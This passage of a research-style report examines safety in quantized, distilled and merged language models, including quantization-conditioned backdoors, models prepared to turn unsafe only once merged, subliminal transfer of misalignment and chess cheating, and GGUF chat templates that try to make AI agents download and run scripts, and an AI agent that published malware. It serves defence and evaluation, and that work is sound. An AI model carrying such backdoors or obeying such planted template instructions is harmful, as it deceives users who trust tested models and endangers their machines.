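The repairs have only been tried on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, not on the smaller models that seem to need them most. Kadadekar found the largest losses in a model with 1 billion parameters. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote one after 4-bit quantization. Small models may also be harder to repair because they have less spare capacity for a correction.

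Large models are also untested. Tan and colleagues' figure of 30 billion parameters refers to memory, and they did not measure safety in models with more than 9 billion. Qwen4 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so a calibration set of 200 requests might hardly use some parts of the model.

None of the four groups tested a GGUF file either. Repackagers might be able to build some of the learned scales into the full-precision weights and then convert the model as usual, but llama.cpp would apply its own rounding, and nobody has shown that the repair would still work afterwards. To use these methods now, repackagers would have to publish in another format or write new software.

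### Whether a repair lasts

A repair made during quantization exists only in the quantized file, so converting the source model again with an ordinary tool produces a file without the repair. With Q-realign, the source is the damaged fine-tuned model, which in the example above answers 44 per cent of harmful requests. Repackagers would have to repeat the repair each time they reissued a file.

Q-resafe can cope with contaminated data. When Chen and colleagues put 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful examples into the data used for quantization and repair, Q-resafe held the 4-bit Llama's attack success rate at about 14 per cent, while it reached between 71 and 96 per cent with the other methods. Further fine-tuning of the finished model is another threat, but none of the four papers tested it.

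Ordinary safeguards seldom survive further training for long. Seth and colleagues cite a study in which light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. There is little reason to expect a repair made in under two hours to hold up better, but it could still help the many people who download a model file and never retrain it.

A company that expects to convert its model several times would do better to repair the full-precision version first, so that every conversion starts from the repaired weights. It would still have to check that the repair works after rounding. Some of the methods in SafeTune make the repair in seconds by adding back the difference between a safe model's weights and those of its base model, a form of merging.

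## Distillation and merging as places for checks

Someone repairing a quantized model can usually compare it with the original. Distillation and merging instead make a new model from older ones, and the new model may keep the safe behaviour of all, some or none of them. Checks at either step need to test which safe behaviour it has kept.

### Whether refusals pass from teacher to student

A student model learns from text its teacher generated, so if nobody asked the teacher for anything harmful, the text contains no refusals to learn from. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled prompts, then fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), there is no documented safety training for the smaller models.

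The student may also lose refusals it already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller chat models from the same families, using only harmless instructions. They formatted the training examples either with the chat template or as plain text. The attack success rates below come from the test on which each student changed most:

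| Student | Test | Before | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On AdvBench, no distilled student's rate exceeded 6 per cent, so the choice of test matters a good deal. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's template, but in their results the combination of the teacher's and student's templates seems to matter more. Gemma's rate was 18.3 per cent when only the student used the chat template, 16.9 per cent when only the teacher did, and 51.4 per cent when both did. Plain text also has a drawback, because the students that used it improved less at following instructions.

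In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless answers from a medical model. Llama's rate of unsafe answers to 50 harmful medical prompts rose from 46 per cent before the training to 86 per cent after it. The medical model's own rate was 66 per cent.

Adding refusals to the training text can make a student model easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on them. On a separate test, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1 per cent of the time. After training, the rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent for Qwen3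 8B. It also rose slightly for Llama 3 8B, but that could have been chance.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that o1-mini's more nuanced replies, which discuss a sensitive subject while staying safe, partly caused the damage. An AI judge classified about a third of the replies as nuanced. Removing them reversed the damage in two of the three student models, but all three remained worse at arithmetic problems than before distillation.

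A safer teacher does not reliably produce a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven teachers write out their reasoning about safety policies and trained six students on it. The teacher's size and safety did not predict the student's safety well, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) also reports uneven benefits from larger teachers. Students' unsafe answers tended to resemble those of the model they had started from. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. A tester who takes one answer per prompt could easily misjudge such a model.

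Behaviours other than refusal are also worth testing. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models gave toxic answers to 20.3 per cent of harmless prompts, close to the 17.7 per cent for ordinary chat models, but stereotyped about twice as often (10.5 against 4.9 per cent).

Some distillation methods try to protect the student. *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) limits how far the weights move and skips highly predictable tokens. This preserved refusals in three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters while they learned to reason. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its student learned to refuse harmful requests without copying the teacher's excessive refusals.

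### Subliminal learning

Reading the training text may not reveal what a student model will learn from it. In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait of its teacher model from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues published the main experiments in *Nature* in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises them. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to favour a particular animal or tree, had it produce only numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. The student named the favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Numbers from a misaligned teacher led its student to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

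This happened mainly when the teacher and student were built from the same base model. The usual explanation is that the teacher's output on any subject reflects how its weights have changed from their starting values. A student with the same starting values can best imitate that output by changing its own weights in a similar direction.

Weak refusals can pass to a student in this way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two models by varying amounts, had them answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. They measured how much of the damage each student inherited:

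inherited share = (student's rate − control student's rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

The rates are attack success rates, and the control student learned from the undamaged teacher. For the most heavily weakened Qwen2.5 7B, the share was (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama 2 7B, the student's rate rose later. It was only 5 per cent when the teacher's rate was 45 per cent, but 25 per cent when the teacher's was 94 per cent. These shares are rough because they are based on 100 test prompts.

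More complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that always tried to cheat at computer chess. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent before training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A test would miss a habit like this unless its prompts included the trigger.

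Researchers disagree about whether a shared starting point is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some between different models, but it was usually faint. They counted the training runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did:

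| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

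In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) regard the effect as fragile. In their experiments it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues still saw it in a small model trained that way. It also depended on the standing instructions. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in 12.9 per cent with no instructions. Testers should therefore include the instructions from the training data when they test a student.

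The form of the training data also matters. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3 per cent of the triggered requests. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token on ordinary instructions refused 19 to 85.5 per cent. Training on text alone seems safer against hidden triggers, but König and colleagues' students inherited weak refusals from text alone.

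In commercial distillation, a large model often teaches a smaller one, and models of different sizes can't share all their starting weights, so subliminal learning is probably a bigger risk for people who fine-tune an open-weight model on the output of someone else's version of it. They may not know which traits to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways of preventing traits from transferring require knowing the trait in advance, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models can acquire related traits as well as the teacher's own.

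### Who can check a distillation

A company that serves the teacher from its own machines sees who sends requests, how often and about what, but it does not see the student. The student's maker has the training text, the starting model and the finished student, so it can run the same safety test on both models. If the teacher is an open-weight model, its developer sees neither the requests nor the student, because the student's maker can run the teacher privately.

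When distillation is unauthorised, the teacher's owner has the strongest interest in checking. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

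In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their joint cybersecurity advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development. The published figures can't establish that, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that they do not measure how much the wider Chinese industry relies on distillation. Martindale's (2026) *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

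Both Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and developers routinely use it on their own models. They object to false accounts, broken terms of use and copied capabilities. Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The experiments on harmless training data partly support this, but they apply equally to distillation with permission. The student model's developer can also add its own safety training, as DeepSeek did for R1. Safety probably depends more on what the developer does after distillation than on whether it had permission.

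The agencies advise companies to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find, because distillers spread their requests over many providers and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make the copied text less useful, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a gentler method, rewriting the reasoning a model displays so that people can still follow it but models trained on it learn less.

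Martindale thinks companies may be able to stop direct extraction fairly easily, but not the purchase of other customers' conversations with a model. Even perfect detection would control only who gets the teacher's text, and would not show whether a student trained on it is safe.

### Merging by adding differences

A person merging models has all the ingredients as files. Many merging methods start from the model that the others were trained from, θ₀, and add a share of what each one learned afterwards:

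θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Each difference in brackets is a "task vector", and λ sets how much of it to add. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the original model, 0.42 after safety training and 0.26 in a version trained on mathematics. The differences are +0.12 and −0.04. With both λs at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.30 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.34, which keeps only a third of the change from safety training. Raising the first λ to 1 gives 0.40. Refusals depend on many weights at once, so nobody can predict from these sums whether the merged model will refuse a request.

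### What a merged model inherits

When all the parent models are safe, the merged model often is too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes merging five specialised models in all ten possible pairs. The merged models complied with almost none of AdvBench's harmful requests, though the test included no jailbreaks.

Results are worse when one of the merged models has had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two chat models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, with their own base models in varying proportions. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell towards the base models' scores of roughly 43 to 60 per cent safe. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge creates no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. That is reasonable for people seeking a harmful model, but not for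 someone who downloads a merged chatbot and expects it to refuse harmful requests.

Testing models separately before merging them isn't enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that deliberately prepared models can each pass safety tests but, once merged, form a model that answers up to 85.4 per cent of harmful requests. The experiments covered nine models and four merging methods.

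Merging can also restore safety. SafeMERGE, a method covered in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), compares a fine-tuned model with a safe one layer by layer and merges only the layers that have drifted from safe behaviour. A safety correction has to be large enough to fix the problem, but too large a correction can make the model less fluent. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that the ordinary merging methods of the time could not both make a model safe and keep it answering harmless requests. According to the 2026 survey, people can also use the same arithmetic to remove safeguards.

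### Checks in a merging tool and a distillation pipeline

| | Merging tool | Distillation pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| What it can inspect | Every parent's weights | Training text; the student before and after |
| Best comparison | Each parent | The student's starting model |
| Repeating the step | Usually easy, given the parents and settings | Hard, because it means repeating the training |
| Simplest repair | Change a λ or drop a parent | Remove suspect text and train again |
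| Likely blind spot | Parents that are unsafe only in combination | Traits that don't show in the text |

A merging tool could try several values of λ and keep the safest result that still answers harmless requests. Distillation is harder to retry because each attempt needs another training run. *DART* (2026) builds the check into the pipeline, with one stage that checks for answers that have become more harmful during distillation and another that trains the student to correct them.

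Testing is more practical in distillation than in merging. A merge can take seconds or minutes, so a test of several hundred prompts may take longer than the merge, and hobbyists who make dozens of merges will be tempted to skip it. Distillation takes hours of training, so the same test adds relatively little time.

Merging tools and distillation pipelines could both easily record where a model came from. A merging tool could automatically fill in GGUF's optional fields for parent models and add the λs used in the merge. A distillation pipeline could record the teacher's name, though someone who distilled a model without permission would presumably leave it out.

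## Tampering that conversion can introduce or reveal

Someone can hide harmful behaviour in a model so that it appears only after quantization. The model passes its safety tests at full precision, but once a user or repackager quantizes it with an ordinary tool, it may write insecure code, refuse harmless requests or help with harmful ones. Researchers call this a quantization-conditioned backdoor. The attack works because a model that behaves well and one that behaves badly can round to the same quantized version. The person converting the file makes no mistake and has no reason to suspect anything.

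### From simple rounding to GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ

Researchers first studied these backdoors in image classifiers, and *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early defence for those models. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used three simple rounding methods to show that language models are vulnerable too. The paper's tampered version of StarCoder, a programming model with 3 billion parameters, wrote secure code in 82.6 per cent of tests at full precision and 2.8 per cent after 8-bit quantization. Its scores for general knowledge and programming ability changed far less, so a public leaderboard would not have exposed the tampering.

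GGUF's more complicated way of rounding weights at first seemed to protect it. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, then obtained similar results with nine GGUF types. The gap between the full-precision and quantized models was 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Dong, Li and Guo (2025), in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, similarly produced safety-trained models that stopped refusing harmful requests once quantized.

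*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to AWQ, GPTQ and the I-quants, a further group of GGUF types. *AGENTQ* (2026) examines the same threat in agents, which can act on a bad instruction as well as repeat it. Few popular formats now look safe just because their rounding is hard to predict. The researchers made all these tampered models themselves, so their experiments can't show how common such models are on public hubs.

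### Testing the file that will run

Backdoors are another reason to test the file that will run, not just the original. Some programs quantize a full-precision model as they load it, so the test has to use the loaded model. A repackager who publishes a model at five presets has to test all five files, because a backdoor might work in some and fail in others.

Comparing the quantized file with the full-precision model can reveal a backdoor. In Kadadekar's tests, ordinary Q4_K_M quantization changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points, so a fall of 80 points would be hard to miss. But the comparison can reveal only behavior that the test prompts trigger. A tester who sends only harmful requests won't notice that a model has begun to recommend one company's products or write insecure code. A better test would include everyday questions and programming tasks, and the tester would look for systematic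 differences in the answers as well as count refusals.

Nobody can test for every possible behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for repairs that work without knowing what the backdoor does.

### How ReQOR repairs a quantized model

*ReQOR* (November 2026) presents a repair that requires the full-precision model, its quantized copy and 50 harmless prompts. The full-precision weights also contain the tampering, but the model behaves normally at that precision, so it can serve as the reference.

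The repair compares the two versions one module at a time. A module here is a single set of weights that multiplies whatever enters it. Rounding in the early modules changes what reaches the later ones, so comparing two complete runs would mix each module's own error with errors inherited from before. ReQOR avoids this by giving both versions of a module the same input:

1. **Record the inputs.** The quantized model answers the 50 prompts, writing up to 16 tokens for each, and the software records the input x that reaches each module.
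2. **Compare the outputs.** The software feeds x to the full-precision module, F, and the quantized module, Q, and subtracts one output from the other: c(x) = F(x) − Q(x).
3. **Find the main directions.** Each difference is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which the arrows mostly point. The software keeps the r most important ones as the columns of a matrix, B.
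4. **Restore them.** The repaired module adds back the part of the difference that lies along those directions:

repaired(x) = Q(x) + (F(x) − Q(x))BBᵀ

Suppose a module has two outputs, and for some input the full-precision version gives (2.0, 1.0) and the quantized version gives (1.4, 0.8). The difference is (0.6, 0.2). If the differences across all the prompts are mostly in the first output, and the repair keeps only that direction, it adds back (0.6, 0). The repaired output is (2.0, 0.8), which is correct in the first output, where quantization changed the module most, and 0.2 too low in the second.

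The user does not have to keep the full-precision model. If W_F and W_Q are the two versions of the weights, the software can calculate K = (W_F − W_Q)ᵀB once, without any training, and store K and B as an adapter. The engine then computes Q(x) + xKBᵀ, with a small extra term for modules that add a constant to their output.

The researchers tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three ways of planting a backdoor and three formats, INT8, NF4 and FP4. Each range below covers the four models and three kinds of backdoor, with rates averaged over the formats:

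| Unwanted behaviour | Full precision | Quantized | Repaired, all directions | Repaired, 32 directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inserts chosen content | 0–0.7% | 16.0–99.3% | 0–1.3% | 0–2.2% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0–3.3% | 10.9–100% | 0–11.3% | 0–11.8% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 0–14.9% | 78.0–91.7% | 0–4.4% | 0–9.8% |

Restoring every direction found in the 50 prompts raised the average model's size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, which defeats much of the purpose of quantizing it. Keeping 32 directions per module raised it to 2.90 gibibytes, an increase of about 3.2 per cent. Fewer directions may be enough, since in three cases the researchers studied more closely, one direction per module reduced the attack success rate to zero in all three formats, using an adapter of less than 4 mebibytes.

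The choice of prompts made little difference in those three cases. General questions, dialogues, mathematics and programming tasks all worked. In two harder cases, the 32-direction repair left between 1.1 and 10.9 per cent, depending on the prompts.

The repair also recovered some of the accuracy lost to quantization. Restoring all directions raised scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.9 to 3.2 points, and the method didn't harm models that nobody had tampered with. Conversion software could therefore apply it to every model without first deciding which ones look suspicious.

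Some existing methods for recovering lost accuracy work similarly. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, one of them, QERA, left an attack success rate of 6.7 per cent when its calibration used the full-precision model's run, and zero when it used the quantized model's own run. Repackagers who use such tools to make their files more accurate might also get some protection, even if they weren't looking for it.

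These measurements might also help detect tampering. In the three cases, the differences between full-precision and quantized modules were 15 to 21 per cent larger in the tampered model than in a clean copy. The leading direction accounted for 32 to 40 per cent of the differences' total squared size, compared with 16 to 25 per cent in the clean copies. But a repackager seldom has a clean copy for comparison, and three models are far too few to set a detection threshold.

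### What the other defences need to know

ReQOR's rivals change the weights or the way they round. They differ in how much the defender has to know about the attack. The results below come from the ReQOR experiments, and the highest rate is the worst average for any combination of model, backdoor and behaviour:

| Defence | What it changes | What the defender needs | Highest rate left | Change in MMLU (points) |
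|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random noise | All the weights | Attack results, to choose the amount of noise | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| FlipGuard | Weights with large rounding errors | Attack results, to choose how many weights to change | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QVec | All the weights | Attack results, to choose the strength | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | Rounding decisions | 1,000 harmless examples and a round of optimisation | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
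| ReQOR, 32 directions | Module outputs | 50 harmless prompts | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 |

Adding random noise is the simplest defence. It moves some weights across a rounding boundary, which disturbs the arrangement the attacker relied on. The right amount is hard to choose. The noise in the table has a standard deviation of 0.001. A tenth of that left rates of up to 47.6 per cent, and ten times as much ruined the models. *Mind the Gap* reports that noise works as well for GGUF's K-quants as for simpler formats, but that the best amount varies between models, with Qwen2.5 3B needing ten times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't easily tell whether the noise has removed it.

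QVec has a similar problem. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, treat the shift caused by rounding as the source of the bad behaviour, and move each weight in the opposite direction before quantizing:

new W = W − α(Q(W) − W)

With the scale of 0.10 used in earlier examples, a weight of 0.449 rounds down to 0.40, a shift of −0.049. If α is 0.3, QVec first raises the weight to 0.464, which rounds up to 0.50. The correction mostly affects weights near a rounding boundary. A weight of 0.42, for example, becomes 0.426 and still rounds to 0.40.

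In one test by Yang and colleagues, a tampered Gemma model with 2 billion parameters inserted a chosen phrase in 80 to 93 per cent of its answers after quantization, and QVec cut this to 0.07 per cent. In another test, QVec did worse than random noise. It reduced refusals of harmless requests from 60.7 to 10.3 per cent, while noise reduced them to 3.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues say the defender needs no knowledge of the attack, but their procedure picks the α with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve accuracy. A defender without samples of the attack can measure accuracy but not the attack success rate.

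FlipGuard changes only the weights with the largest rounding errors, and its designers also used attack results to choose how many weights to change. For the table, the ReQOR researchers fixed the settings of QVec and FlipGuard in advance. Both might do better with tuning, though a real defender would probably have to fix the settings in advance too.

QuantGuard does not need attack results. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adjusting important rounding decisions before quantization while keeping the model's outputs and weights close to the original. The paper reports that QuantGuard lowered the attack success rate of six models to about that of clean ones. The 63 per cent in the table comes from a single combination, and in the others QuantGuard left no more than 3.8 per cent. On this evidence, it is ReQOR's closest competitor among the methods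 that need no information about the attack, although it takes more computing. All the figures in the table come from the group that designed ReQOR, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Where the defences fail

Most of these results concern one family of backdoors. The older defences hardly worked against the newer kind from *Widening the Gap*. Quantized models misbehaved 68.2 per cent of the time without a defence, 58.7 per cent after random noise, 65.6 per cent after QVec and 69.4 per cent after QuantGuard. ReQOR reduced the rate to 6.9 per cent with 32 directions and 0.3 per cent with all of them. The 32-direction version was much less effective on Qwen2.5 7B, the largest model tested, where the rates were still 22 and 29 per cent in the two 4-bit formats.

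An attacker who knew about ReQOR might design a backdoor that barely shows on harmless prompts, a case the ReQOR paper lists as untested. The ReQOR, QVec and QuantGuard experiments all used the same three other formats, not GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ. The evidence for repairing a GGUF file is therefore mostly about adding random noise, the defence that is hardest to set correctly.

All five defences also need the full-precision weights. A repackager has them, but a laptop user who downloads only the GGUF file would have to download the much larger original as well. An honest repackager is therefore the natural person to run the repair.

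A dishonest converter can plant a backdoor in a clean model during quantization. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Rounding Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, with success rates near 100 per cent in most of their experiments. They used small models, but Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 extension to language models. Yang and colleagues also state that QVec offers no protection when the attacker supplies the quantization tool. Because the original model is clean in this attack, the useful precautions are testing the converted file, repeating the conversion with a trusted tool, or both.

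If a backdoor is already active at full precision, ReQOR would treat the bad behaviour as correct and might restore it where quantization had weakened it.

### Malicious content outside the parameters

A GGUF file can be dangerous even when its parameters are sound. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which found five with malicious GGUF files. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The other three had chat templates that tried to make AI agents download and run a script. The models otherwise ran normally.

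These five models were about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories scanned, which numbered 226,310 according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. A scan finds only the kinds of tampering it looks for, and this one would not have detected a backdoor in the parameters. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by the next day, but nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. Despite the title of Düzgün's post, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. One person may download a file several times, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, points out that loading the file was not enough to start the trojan.

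llama.cpp and similar engines interpret templates in a restricted environment, so a poisoned template can't take over the computer by itself. Its hidden instructions have to persuade the model, and then either the user has to run a command or an agent needs permission to run one. Düzgün cites work by Fogel and colleagues (2026), who had already shown poisoned templates working in laboratory tests on 18 models and four engines. Files in the safetensors format usually come with a template too, stored separately.

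Comparing the template with the original developer's would catch much of this tampering, though a difference isn't proof of an attack, because repackagers sometimes correct faulty templates. Showing the user the changed lines would be an easy first step. The comparison works less well for fine-tuned models whose makers wrote their own templates, and all five malicious repositories advertised "uncensored" or similarly altered models, which seldom come from the original developer.

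### What scanners and hubs check

Cornelißen reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site scans uploads for malware only if they are smaller than 2 gigabytes. At the 4.9 bits per weight of Q4_K_M, that limit covers models with up to about 3.3 billion parameters, and most models that people run on a good laptop are larger. Düzgün also found that antivirus engines do not recognise one of the two trojans in the form in which the file stores it.

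As a simple protection, the safetensors loader rejects any file that contains data beyond its declared parameters, whereas GGUF engines ignore the extra data and load the model. A GGUF file also declares where its parameters end, so llama.cpp could warn about unexplained data with little extra work.

Düzgün published a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights, which makes it a working example of a safety repair in conversion software. Cornelißen, who wrote about the tool when it was only days old, had not tested it and advised people to read its code and run it in isolation.

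A hub needs to examine each new version of a file, not only the first. The two repositories with the trojan had harmless templates at first, and their owner replaced them two to four days later. For the same reason, a company that has approved a model should keep that exact copy instead of fetching the latest one. The same account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B". A hub could look for that pattern before any harmful file appears.

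Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one file, with 173 downloads, was still available from Ollama's library that day, and Cornelißen used its digital fingerprint to confirm that it was identical. Hubs could block exact copies by sharing the fingerprints of files they remove, but an attacker can change a file slightly to give it a new fingerprint.

Scanners can also miss repositories that contain no model weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that contained programs for stealing passwords and keys. One had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day they appeared, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

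### The conversion service as a target

A hub that converts models for its users gives attackers another target. In February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer reported that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors. The attacker could have altered models that people submitted for conversion and proposed changes to other people's repositories under the service's name. The service existed partly for safety, because older model formats could run hidden code when opened.

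Hubs remain attractive targets. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. The article also mentions Nvidia's purchase of the company, which would put the largest model hub and the core llama.cpp team under the leading maker of AI chips.

A hub that converts models centrally could run ReQOR or a refusal test on every model it quantizes, using computing power that hobbyists don't have, and most users would benefit without doing anything. But anyone who took over the service could tamper with all of those models at once. A repair makes such tampering harder to spot, because people expect a repaired model to differ from an ordinary conversion. A hub offering this service should run each conversion in isolation, without credentials for other repositories, and publish the settings so that outsiders can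 repeat the work. It should also test the finished files on separate machines, so that an attacker who controls the converter does not also control the test.

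## Proving that a converted file matches its source

If someone hijacks a conversion service or a repackager misrepresents a file, an outsider could in principle detect it by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. This is not yet practical for most GGUF files because their makers don't record enough about how they converted them. Digital signatures are closer to practical use, but they can't show that a converted file matches its source.

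### What a signature proves

To sign a model, a program computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check their own files against the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this. One signature covers the weights, tokenizer and settings, and it is stored in a separate file so that the model stays unchanged. Because long-lived keys can be stolen, the format also works with Sigstore, a signing project that ties each signature to an online identity through a short-lived certificate.

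CoSAI distinguishes three claims a signer might make about a model: that it has a certain hash, that it was made from stated inputs by a stated process, or that it has some property, such as a test score. The current format mainly supports the first claim, but the laptop user with a quantized copy of Qwen4 needs the second. A signed claim can also be false. CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting a signer who lies, which they can do only after someone discovers the lie.

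Some large companies now sign their models. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed all its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives commands for checking the signatures on Granite models, though it still calls signing "an experimental feature".

Ordinary uploaders used to sign almost nothing. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted 2.02 million changes to Hugging Face repositories in 2023. Uploaders had signed about 1,240 of them (0.1 per cent), and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, the signed share was 97.1 per cent. Even there, about a quarter of the signatures failed, nearly always because of a problem with the signer's public key, most often its expiry. These figures predate the model-signing software and count signed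 uploads rather than signed models, but they suggest that few people will sign unless a hub requires it.

### Lists of components

A machine-readable component list, or AI bill of materials, could record the information that a signature leaves out. It lists a model's parts and origins, such as its licence, training data and parent model, in a standard form.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average bill scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. About 73 per cent gave a licence and 39 per cent named a data set, but only 211 models had a description the researchers considered meaningful. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the scores measure how much information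 uploaders provide, not how many uploaders publish a bill.

Even a list with a perfect score would not contain enough information to repeat a quantization. Liu and Tsai examined CycloneDX, the standard behind these lists, and a draft internet standard for recording a model's history. Neither requires the calibration data used in a conversion, or enough detail about the compiler and processor to recreate the setup.

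### The audit of 198 repositories

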